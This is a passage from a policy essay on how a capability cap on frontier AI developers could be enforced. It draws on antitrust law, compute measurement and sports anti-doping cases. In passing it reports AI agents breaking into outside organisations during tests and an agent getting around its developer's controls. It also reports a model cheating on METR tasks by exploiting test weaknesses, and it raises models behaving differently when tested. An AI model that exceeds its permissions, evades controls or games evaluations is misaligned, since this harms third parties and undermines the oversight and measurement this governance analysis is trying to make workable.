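A national government has by far the most power over a developer. It can close an office or a data centre, fine a company and prosecute its directors. But no US federal law yet requires frontier developers to hold a licence that the government could revoke. Such a law would not have to cover many companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten frontier developers in the country. It argues that the law should regulate the company instead of each model, as American law already does with banks and insurers. It also argues that the law might apply once a company's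 yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. The paper does not propose licences or a cap, but a law with that trigger could do what the FIA does with new teams, because it would apply to a company while it was still building its first frontier model.

However, a government also has an interest in the result. The FIA does not mind which team wins, but the American government wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and its defence department buys systems from the American companies. The government might hesitate to exclude a developer it depends on.

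The EU can already exclude a developer's models from its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of exclusion is a much stronger deterrent than the fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has a 50% chance of being caught. On average, the largest fine would then cost it 1.5% of its annual revenue, and a year's exclusion from Europe would cost it 12.5%. If it expected to gain an extra 5% of revenue by breaking the rule, it would risk the fine but not the exclusion.

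The Commission can use this power only to enforce the Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but does not limit how capable a model can be. The Act also mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. If a company kept its best model in-house and used it to develop the next one, the Commission could do little about it. Amodei worries most about this use.

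Chip makers and cloud providers can refuse to supply the computing power that every frontier developer needs. A refusal would slow down the developer's next model, though the chips already in its data centres would keep working. Suppliers' own interests also make them poor enforcers. They would lose a large customer, and some of them compete with the developers they supply. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and makes rival models. If several suppliers agreed to cut off the same developer, it could sue them for an illegal boycott. Suppliers would be more useful in carrying out a government's order, provided that someone could tell them who had broken the rule, perhaps with the help of chip tracking.

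An industry body such as the one Hassabis proposes would have the least power over developers. A skater banned by the International Skating Union could not go to the Olympics, because the International Olympic Committee recognises no other body for the sport. A developer that left an AI standards body would lose a certificate, and perhaps few of its customers would notice. The certificate would become valuable if a government, an insurer or large buyers refused to deal with developers that lacked one, but the body's power to exclude would then depend on their refusal.

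### When rivals agree to slow down

A government can impose a cap without developers' agreement, but developers who agree on one among themselves may be forming a cartel. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to companies, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid such an agreement. A later statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives only partial protection. Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

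American courts give sports competitors more freedom to agree on limits because they have to cooperate to produce the sport at all. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that college football could not exist unless the colleges agreed on some limits. It therefore weighed the good and bad effects of their joint television plan before striking it down, instead of condemning the plan automatically. AI developers could not easily use this argument, since their products exist without any agreement between them.

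Developers would have to rely on a safety argument, which an older case makes difficult. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court would not let them argue that competition itself was too dangerous, because that was a decision for Congress. Developers could reply that losing control of AI would be far worse than a badly built bridge, and they might well be right, but they would still have to make that argument to Congress rather than to a court.

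European law is at least as strict. In *Case C-333/21, European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union listed limits on production capacity among the agreements between rivals that are so harmful that nobody needs to prove their effects. It added that a legitimate aim is not decisive. A compute quota that developers agreed on privately would look rather like such a limit. Companies can ask for an exemption, but the court requires them to prove, with convincing evidence, that they meet every condition for it.

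Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that competition lawyers disagree about a joint slowdown, and recalls a European case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The case shows that an agreement about technical development can be a cartel even without price-fixing. The precedent is imperfect because AI developers would say that their slowdown protected the public from a danger, whereas the carmakers withheld a public benefit.

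On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in an American court. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down and thereby made the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they oppose "collective restraint", which their lead lawyer thinks would leave safety to private deals between profit-seeking companies.

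Their evidence, as Huamani describes it, consists largely of public statements. Four executives said within a day that they broadly agreed with one another, but agreeing that a slowdown would be good doesn't commit them to carrying one out. The complaint also cites the employees' July letter, which asks Washington for help. That letter is weak evidence of a conspiracy because American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even if the action would restrict competition. The companies would be in more legal danger if they had privately agreed on dates or quantities.

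Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to enable their talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies then asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The administration called this "moat-digging", suspecting the companies of trying to keep out new competitors. Altman, by contrast, had written that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes. A company doesn't need to wait to do what it can do alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but a shared speed limit requires the other companies to take part.

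It is reasonable to suspect that developers might use a cap to shut out competitors. In the contest model, developers could gain from a cap that did outsiders no good, and they would gain even more if it also kept newcomers out. An exemption could guard against this if it covered only stated safety measures, expired after a fixed time and gave newcomers a right of appeal. These conditions are close to those the Court of Justice set for football.

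### What developers have done without an authority

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025), Dasdan wrote that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize" in AI and attributed this to a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

Two months later Anthropic seemed to prove him right. It had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which resembles the reasoning of Schelling's hockey player.

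But in the summer both leading companies did hold back, each without waiting for anyone else. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Holland & Knight add that OpenAI slowed its wider development work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another agent got around its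 controls.

These pauses count against the claim that no company will ever hold back alone, though they fall far short of a capability cap. Each followed an accident, and a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop them, since it may face lawsuits and lose customers. Continuing is then not clearly the better choice, so Dasdan's prisoner's dilemma doesn't arise. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. They are weak evidence of what a developer would do if its own systems were behaving well and the danger came from the whole field's progress. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence because it wasn't only a response to an accident, but six weeks is still short.

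The government's main contribution so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also deals with how a company supervises itself, so a developer could comply fully without slowing down.

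The chip maker Nvidia and five of its customers have all signed the accord, which might help if a later agreement made the supply of chips depend on good conduct. Gizmodo reported that in October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead what he calls a Super Intelligence Force. For now, a signatory that dismissed its auditor would risk angering a president who can make business difficult for it, but it would not lose any licence or market access.

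## Choose a quantity that outsiders can measure

An authority that can exclude a developer still has to find out whether the developer broke the rule. In motor racing this is usually quick, because teams leave their cars in a closed area after the race, where FIA inspectors can weigh them and take them apart without relying on the teams' own figures. George Russell finished first in the 2024 Belgian Grand Prix but was disqualified a few hours later because his Mercedes was 1.5 kg under the minimum weight.

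A racing team has to bring its best car to the track to win, but an AI developer can get a lot of use from a system it never releases. The system can write the company's code and run its experiments, and outsiders may not know it exists. Whoever drafts a cap should therefore find out who can measure the quantity it limits, how precisely, and after what delay.

### A model that outsiders know by its results

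For example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved a problem about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, quotes OpenAI's account that it launched the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone else had solved two famous problems, and that its agents had a proof by 5 September.

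On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* first revealed that the company had started training the model on 28 August. OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest reinforcement learning run the same day, so the two may be the same run. The model solved a famous problem eight days after this training began, but outsiders could not know how quickly it had done so for another 16 days. By then it had resolved more than 100 other open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. A regulator that waited for an announcement before testing the model would have been weeks late.

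On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of results from the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts in the 372 groups and reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by the commercial ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it did not name the model or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

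Outsiders can't calculate the model's success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9%, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, one group may answer several problems, and outsiders can't tell how hard the other problems were. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, the manuscripts give only a lower bound on the model's ability, but a cap needs an upper bound.

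Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to judge an unseen system. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, regardless of where the proof came from. About 42% of the main results came with such a proof. Human readers have to check the rest. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

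Even a Lean proof can leave questions about what was proved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

Later in October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and showed the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five outside physicists. The committee accepted the result after 15 days, having checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, though its members did not claim to understand the written proof fully (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). This is encouraging for outside auditing, since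 a small group with privileged access confirmed a claim that the public could not check. But this was a single success, and one that OpenAI wanted people to believe. A developer with an equally sudden gain in hacking or AI research might have good reasons to keep it secret, and might have no proof to show if it did disclose it.

At the end of November, twelve weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Infobae still described the model as not public, so a cap on released models would not have applied to it.

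### Five quantities that a cap could limit

A cap could limit a model's score on a test, the compute used to train it, a company's total compute, the company's spending, or the public release of models. The table gives rough judgements of how well outsiders can see each one.

| What the cap limits | Who can see it | How precisely | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The developer, and outsiders with access to the model | Closely on one test setup, but setups can disagree widely | Days or weeks with access, perhaps never without it |
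| Training compute | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Closely from internal logs, within a factor of several from outside | Immediately for an auditor inside, months later for others |
| Total compute | The developer and its suppliers, and partly anyone with satellite images | Fairly well for capacity, poorly for its use | Often before a data centre opens |
| Spending | The developer, its accountants and tax authorities | Well for the total, less well by purpose | Months after the year ends |
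| Public release | Anyone | Exactly | Immediately |

Public release is the easiest quantity to observe, but limiting it does the least to address the danger that worries Amodei, which is a company using its best model to build the next one. A limit on release alone could even encourage companies to keep strong models to themselves.

The AI Futures Project has a variant that replaces the limit on a model's score with a waiting period. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A date is much easier to check than a score, and companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research. Auditors would still have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which is harder than checking a date.

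Accountants know how to check spending records, but the work is slow. The FIA announced Red Bull's overspending in the 2021 season in October 2022, when the next season was nearly over. A ten-month delay matters little in a sport with a championship every year, but in AI it would be several times as long as the lead one American company usually has over another.

Total compute is hard to hide because a large data centre needs land, chips and a lot of electricity. But from outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a new model. Checking the AI Futures Project's compute shares therefore requires auditors inside the company, although the project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

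The auditors would also have trouble telling safety research from work that makes models more capable, because much research does both. The project would therefore make companies publish what they do with the safety share, including most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and give its rivals the benefit. Publication is easy to check, but it could discourage companies from doing safety research on their most valuable systems, whose details they want to keep secret. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to about 25% if the arrangement worked.

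Most supporters of a cap really want to limit the risk of a catastrophe, which none of these quantities measures. The project would eventually like to limit that risk directly, for example to 1% a month for each company. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would average their estimates. A company could then go faster if it showed that doing so was safe. But nobody can measure a 1% chance of losing control of AI in the way that an inspector weighs a car. The estimates would depend on the assessors' judgement, and the project concedes that a hostile government could abuse a limit based on them more easily than a limit on compute.

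### Why one model can have several scores

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out the aim and the rules by trying things, and the score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored less than 1% when the test came out.

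On a single day in September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, with two different harnesses under the same game rules. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with the other, which used features that OpenAI had designed to help its models manage long histories.

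The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the standard harness gives nobody special help. That makes sense for a ranking, just as a sport might make everyone use the same tyres. But a cap is meant to limit what a developer could do with the model, and a developer will use the best tools it has. If a rule set the limit at 80%, a test with the standard harness would pass a model that scored well over the limit with its developer's own tools. A drafter should therefore ask for the highest score that a competent team can get, even though this makes scores harder to compare.

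METR's time horizon is a more ambitious measure because it expresses ability in hours of human work. METR first finds out how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. A horizon of eight hours means that the model would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person a working day, however long the model itself takes.

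In June 2026 METR reported three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model had cheated on some tasks by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. The lowest figure counts those runs as failures, the middle one excludes them and the highest counts them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, because it has too few very long tasks to reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours.

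An invented example shows how the results can spread so far. Suppose a model honestly completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, cheats on another 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if METR ignores those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. If each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55, the success rate falls to 50% at about 13, 29 or 40 hours, respectively. The 20-point difference in success rate triples the horizon because success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so even a small increase in the success rate moves the 50% point to much longer tasks.

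Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how well a model does honest work, but more doubtful for a safety rule. A model that can find and exploit a hole in its test has a skill that should worry regulators, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July. Under a 24-hour cap, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal on METR's first count and far over the limit on the other two, and OpenAI would argue for the first.

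The AI Futures Project would include some private tests in its capability index, which would make the score harder to manipulate. It would also let auditors test models that a company has not released. But a combined score still depends on decisions about harnesses and cheating in each test. The text of a capability cap should settle these decisions and specify the version of each test and how much compute the model may use while taking it. Even then, a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

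### Estimating training compute from outside

The public knows little about the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, although it looks like a firmer quantity, since a company's own logs record most of what is needed to calculate it. OpenAI declined to state the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and such secrecy has since become normal among companies that do not release their models' weights (the numbers that training produces). In the October statement about the mathematics model, OpenAI likewise estimated the compute behind an average result but gave no figure for training.

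Outsiders therefore have to estimate. The usual method is to multiply the number of chips the company used, the operations each chip can do per second, the fraction of that speed it reached in practice, and the length of training. With 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 35% of full speed for 90 days, the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if an outsider knows only that the company ran 80,000 to 150,000 of these chips at 25% to 45% of full speed for 60 to 120 days, the total could be anything from 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 7.0 × 10²⁶, a sevenfold range. (These figures are invented too.) Estimates this rough can show that models are growing, but not that a particular company exceeded its limit by 50%.

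A regulator can get better information by asking developers for it. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when the compute for a general-purpose model meant for the European market passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission does not have to publish the number, so a government can get an early report without making a company's secrets public. It still has to trust the report or send someone to check the logs. The rule must also define which stages count as training, because an old definition might leave out later stages that improve the model.

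### Cheats whom sport does not catch

Sport enforces its rules less well than the weighing of a racing car suggests. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich and colleagues (2018) asked 2,167 athletes about doping at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games. Athletes are unlikely to admit to doping in an ordinary survey, so the researchers used a method that hides what each answer means.

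Each athlete thought of a person's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question: whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete said whether he or she had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past twelve months. Only the athlete knew which question a "yes" referred to. About a third of the athletes should have received the harmless question, and half of those should have answered yes. If 46% of all answers are yes, the harmless question accounts for about 17 points. The remaining 29 points come from the two-thirds who answered about doping, so about 44% of those athletes admitted it.

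Researchers surveyed athletes at two events and estimated that 43.6% of those at the World Championships and 57.1% of those at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Biological tests at the same events were positive in only 0.5% and 3.6% of cases. After allowing for careless or dishonest answers, the researchers concluded that at least 30% and 45% had doped.

Later work has made these numbers less certain. Petróczi and colleagues (2022) published a second indirect survey from the same two events, which used a different method. It gave about 21% and 11%, and ranked the two events in the opposite order by doping rate. The large gap between the surveys suggests that the answers depended a good deal on how athletes understood the instructions. A separate study of blood samples estimated that about 18% of the athletes at the World Championships had used blood doping, which is only one kind of doping. The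 true figure for all doping there could be well below 44%, but all these estimates are dozens of times higher than the share of positive tests.

In the other case, inspectors could examine the equipment. In the second half of the 2019 season, Ferrari's Formula One cars became very fast on the straights and started from first place at six races in a row. The rules limited fuel flow to the engine to 100 kg an hour, and a sensor measured the flow. Rival teams suspected that Ferrari was pushing more fuel through between the sensor's readings. Ferrari denied breaking the rules.

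The FIA investigated through the winter and announced in February 2020 that it had reached a settlement with Ferrari on confidential terms. Seven other teams protested publicly. The FIA replied that it was not fully satisfied that the engine had always been legal, but could not produce unequivocal evidence of a breach because the matter was so complex. It required a second fuel-flow sensor for 2020. Ferrari won no races that season and fell from second to sixth in the championship. This fits the rivals' suspicion but does not prove it, because the car had other weaknesses.

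The FIA had advantages in this case that no AI regulator has today. It had written the rule, it owned the championship, and it could take the engine apart. It still could not prove what had happened during a finished race. An auditor who checks AI companies' compute logs only periodically would have a similar problem, and would need to decide in advance what evidence is enough to punish a company.

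### How good detection has to be

The contest model gives a rough idea of how often an authority has to catch cheats. Take the same four developers, with a prize of 100 and a cost k of 0.4, and a cap that halves each one's effort to 23.4. A developer that keeps to the cap receives 25 and pays 9.4, which leaves 15.6. Now suppose that one of them breaks it while the other three, whose efforts add up to Y = 70.3, obey. Its best effort is

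x = √(VY/k) − Y ≈ 62.

A developer that breaks the cap wins 47% of the prize and spends 24.9, so it earns 22.1, about 6.4 more than if it had kept to the cap. If the authority catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty F, cheating is unprofitable when pF is greater than 6.4. The penalty must exceed 64, about four times what an honest developer earns, if the chance of detection is 10%, but only about 7.1 if the chance is 90%.

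Very large penalties are hard to collect. A government may not want to ruin a company its army depends on, and a court will hesitate to impose a penalty far greater than what the company gained from the breach. If the most an authority can take is everything the cheat earned (22.1), it must catch at least 29% of cheats.

These figures assume that the authority can recognise a breach when it looks for one. Suppose instead that its measurements are so rough that it can prove a breach only if a developer more than doubles the permitted effort. A developer could then double its effort without penalty and gain 5.6, nearly nine-tenths of what unrestricted cheating would bring. The outside estimate of training compute has a sevenfold range, which is much wider than this twofold margin. A cap on training compute that relied only on such estimates would therefore deter very little, however large the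 penalty.

If 43.6% of the athletes at the World Championships had doped in the past year and 0.5% of tests were positive, each test of a doper had about a 1 in 90 chance of catching them. To deter an athlete who expected only one such test, the penalty would have to be about 90 times the gain from doping. This overstates the problem, because athletes face many tests over a career and some who had doped during the year would have been clean by the championships. But it does suggest why long bans have not ended doping.

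Repeated checks help an AI regulator as well. An auditor with a 10% chance of noticing a breach in any one month has a 72% chance of noticing it within a year, if the monthly chances are independent. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators over occasional inspections. But a year may be too long if the company can use that time to gain a lead that no later penalty takes away.

An audit must also avoid accusing honest developers. Suppose that one developer in ten cheats, and that an audit catches 90% of cheaters but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest developers. A third of all accusations would then be false. A regulator that excluded companies on such evidence would soon lose in court, and honest developers would have less reason to comply if they might be punished anyway.

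### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

Measuring capabilities may increase risk. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which two teams take greater risks once they know each other's capabilities. The model assumes that the team with the better performance always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each trades safety for performance as before, but now luck also plays a part. If a state's performance is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

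1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where m is what they call decisiveness. When m is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning. When m is 6, the same lead gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one, in which any lead at all guarantees victory.

The paper then compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to overtake the one ahead, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the main example, where the states are bitter rivals, the second effect is stronger when m is above 6, so publicity makes a disaster more likely. Below 6, publicity makes the race safer.

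The authors illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. With Sputnik, information had the opposite effect. The launch showed the Americans that a close rival had got there first, and they sped up. The authors chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases show how it could work but don't test it.

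OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes looks like a small case of the second kind. The company launched its agents within days of hearing that others had solved famous problems, and Willison says mathematicians had been passing around a rumour about Anthropic. A vague report of a rival's success was enough to start a large effort, though there is no sign that OpenAI relaxed its safety precautions to do it.

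Whether published scores would make AI safer therefore depends partly on whether short leads last, which was disputed earlier. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads fade, m is low and publishing is fairly safe. If AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a permanent one, m is high. In that case, publishing the exact positions of the leading American companies could make each of them more reckless, because they are only a few months apart.

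The model contains no cap or enforcer, though, so a state that learns its rival's position can respond only by changing its own level of safety. Under an enforced cap, a breach would bring a penalty, and a company that could see its rivals complying would have less reason to fear falling behind. Auditors therefore need the detailed measurements most. They could keep the scores confidential and tell other developers only whether each company was within the limit, which would reveal much less about how close the companies were to each other.

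That report could be valuable even without a heavy penalty. In the stag hunt described earlier, with a 20% risk of losing control, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. A trustworthy auditor could raise that side's estimate above 44%, whereas a promise from the rival might not.

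## Account for rival states

In April 2018 Porsche took a retired endurance racing car to the Spa circuit in Belgium, after removing the features that slowed it down and were there only to satisfy its old championship's rules. The car lapped the track in 1 minute 41.8 seconds, about 0.8 seconds faster than Lewis Hamilton's record lap in a Formula One car. Porsche had not entered the Formula One championship, so its lap earned no points there. Hamilton lost nothing, and the teams that obeyed the FIA's limits had no reason to regret doing so.

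An AI developer that stays outside a cap still competes with those inside it. It sells to the same customers, and its government may use its systems against their governments in a cyberattack or a war. Suppose, in the contest model, a cap holds three of four equal developers to half their former effort, and the fourth is in a country that never signed. With the same prize of 100 and cost of 0.4 per unit of effort as before, each of the three may use 23.4 units. The outsider will choose about 62, as the lone cheat did, and take 47% of the prize, but no authority can penalise it. The other three each get about 18% instead of 25%. They still earn slightly more than in an unrestricted race (8.3 instead of 6.25) because they save so much on effort. A company might accept that, but a government that sees the prize as military power probably would not, because it would care more about the outsider's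 47% share.

### A state that cheated at sport

Governments sometimes compete through sport, and Russia's doping programme shows how a government can defeat the rules. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated it for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and published two reports in 2016. He found that from 2011 to 2015 the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes told the sports ministry about positive results before recording them. A deputy minister decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as clean.

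Cheating at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi required a different method because foreign experts were working in the laboratory. At night during the Games, staff passed selected athletes' sealed sample bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall to officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, who had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. Staff then replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had supplied months earlier and put the bottles back. Russia finished first in the medal table. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the cover-ups or benefited from them. The Russian government denied organising the scheme.

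Routine testing exposed none of this because the people running the tests were part of the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA in 2010, but WADA then had no power to investigate inside a country. He and his wife Yuliya, a runner, eventually took their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, which aired it in December 2014. Grigory Rodchenkov, the director of the Moscow laboratory, fled to the United States and described the Sochi operation to the New York Times in 2016.

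The sanctions were heavy by sporting standards. The governing body of athletics shut out Russia's federation for more than seven years, and at the 2018 Winter Games 168 Russians had to compete under a neutral flag. WADA also demanded the Moscow laboratory's records, and when they arrived in 2019 it found that someone had deleted and altered some of them. WADA responded with a four-year ban from major events, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two. During the ban, Russians who met certain conditions could still compete without their flag and anthem. They won 71 medals at the Tokyo Olympics, up from the 56 a smaller Russian team won in Rio five years earlier. Russia's sports minister during the doping scheme became a deputy prime minister.

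The sanctions therefore damaged Russia's prestige, but they did not produce a full confession or keep most of its athletes at home. Other countries could tolerate this, because a clean team that loses to a doped one loses only medals. They could keep testing their own athletes during the roughly four years between the start of the scheme and the first major sanction. A state that discovered after four years that its rival had been secretly training forbidden AI systems might have no time left to respond. An AI agreement that left each government to inspect its own developers would also repeat the mistake of letting a Moscow laboratory test Russian athletes.

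### How long one country could hold back

How long a country can safely slow down alone depends partly on how far ahead it is. In January 2026 Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index mentioned earlier, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them, while the leading American ones were closed, so this was also roughly the lag between open and closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found a similar lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

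These measurements cover only released models on particular tests. OpenAI's mathematics model was still unreleased twelve weeks after its first famous proof. If American developers often hold models back that long and Chinese developers do not, the true gap is nearly three months wider than the published one.

Estimates of how quickly China would catch up if the United States stopped are judgements, since the United States has never stopped. The AI Futures Project thinks that China trails by 4 to 8 months but would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American discoveries and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months.

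A simple calculation shows where the two estimates might differ. Let L be the American lead, in months of progress at the present speed. If the United States slows to a fraction u of that speed while China continues at a fraction v, China catches up after

L/(v − u) months.

Suppose the United States leads China by six months. If the United States stops completely and China keeps its full speed, China catches up in six months. If China slows to half speed without American models to learn from, it takes 12 months. If the United States only slows to a quarter of its present speed, the lead lasts 24 months when China falls to half speed, but eight months when China keeps its full speed. So a drafter needs to know how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, and cannot infer this from the measured lag.

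### Whether restraint gives away the lead

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's view that American laboratories need their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. This is a serious argument, because a defender with the stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. But Bessent also said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than his first remark suggests, although Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier despite having weaker chips.

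The AI Futures Project expects American restraint to be worthwhile even if China does not join in. American companies would have weaker models for Chinese ones to distil or steal, and they could use the time to improve their security, which is far from good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Racing to build a superhuman system gains the United States almost nothing if a spy copies it the next week. China might also slow down for its own safety. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

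That last step is hard because the government would have to notice that China was close, perhaps from models that Chinese developers had not released, and act early enough to allow for a new training run, which takes months. With an expected grace period of a year and a four-month training run, for example, work would have to resume after about eight months. How much harm a mistake would do depends on whether short leads last, which is unsettled.

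The project uses invented but considered figures to illustrate how much the delay might help. It supposes that racing through the most dangerous stage at full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from people. Careful regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China might reduce this to about 40%. That reduction would be very valuable, but the remaining risk would still be unacceptable, so the project aims for domestic limits to lead to an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades more time.

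The United States can also slow outsiders by restricting chip sales, a means the FIA lacks. On 16 November it extended its controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. President Trump acknowledged a limit to this tactic that week when he said that "China makes chips too", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing threatened countermeasures within a day, two days before Trump and Xi met.

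### Why states rarely limit their weapons

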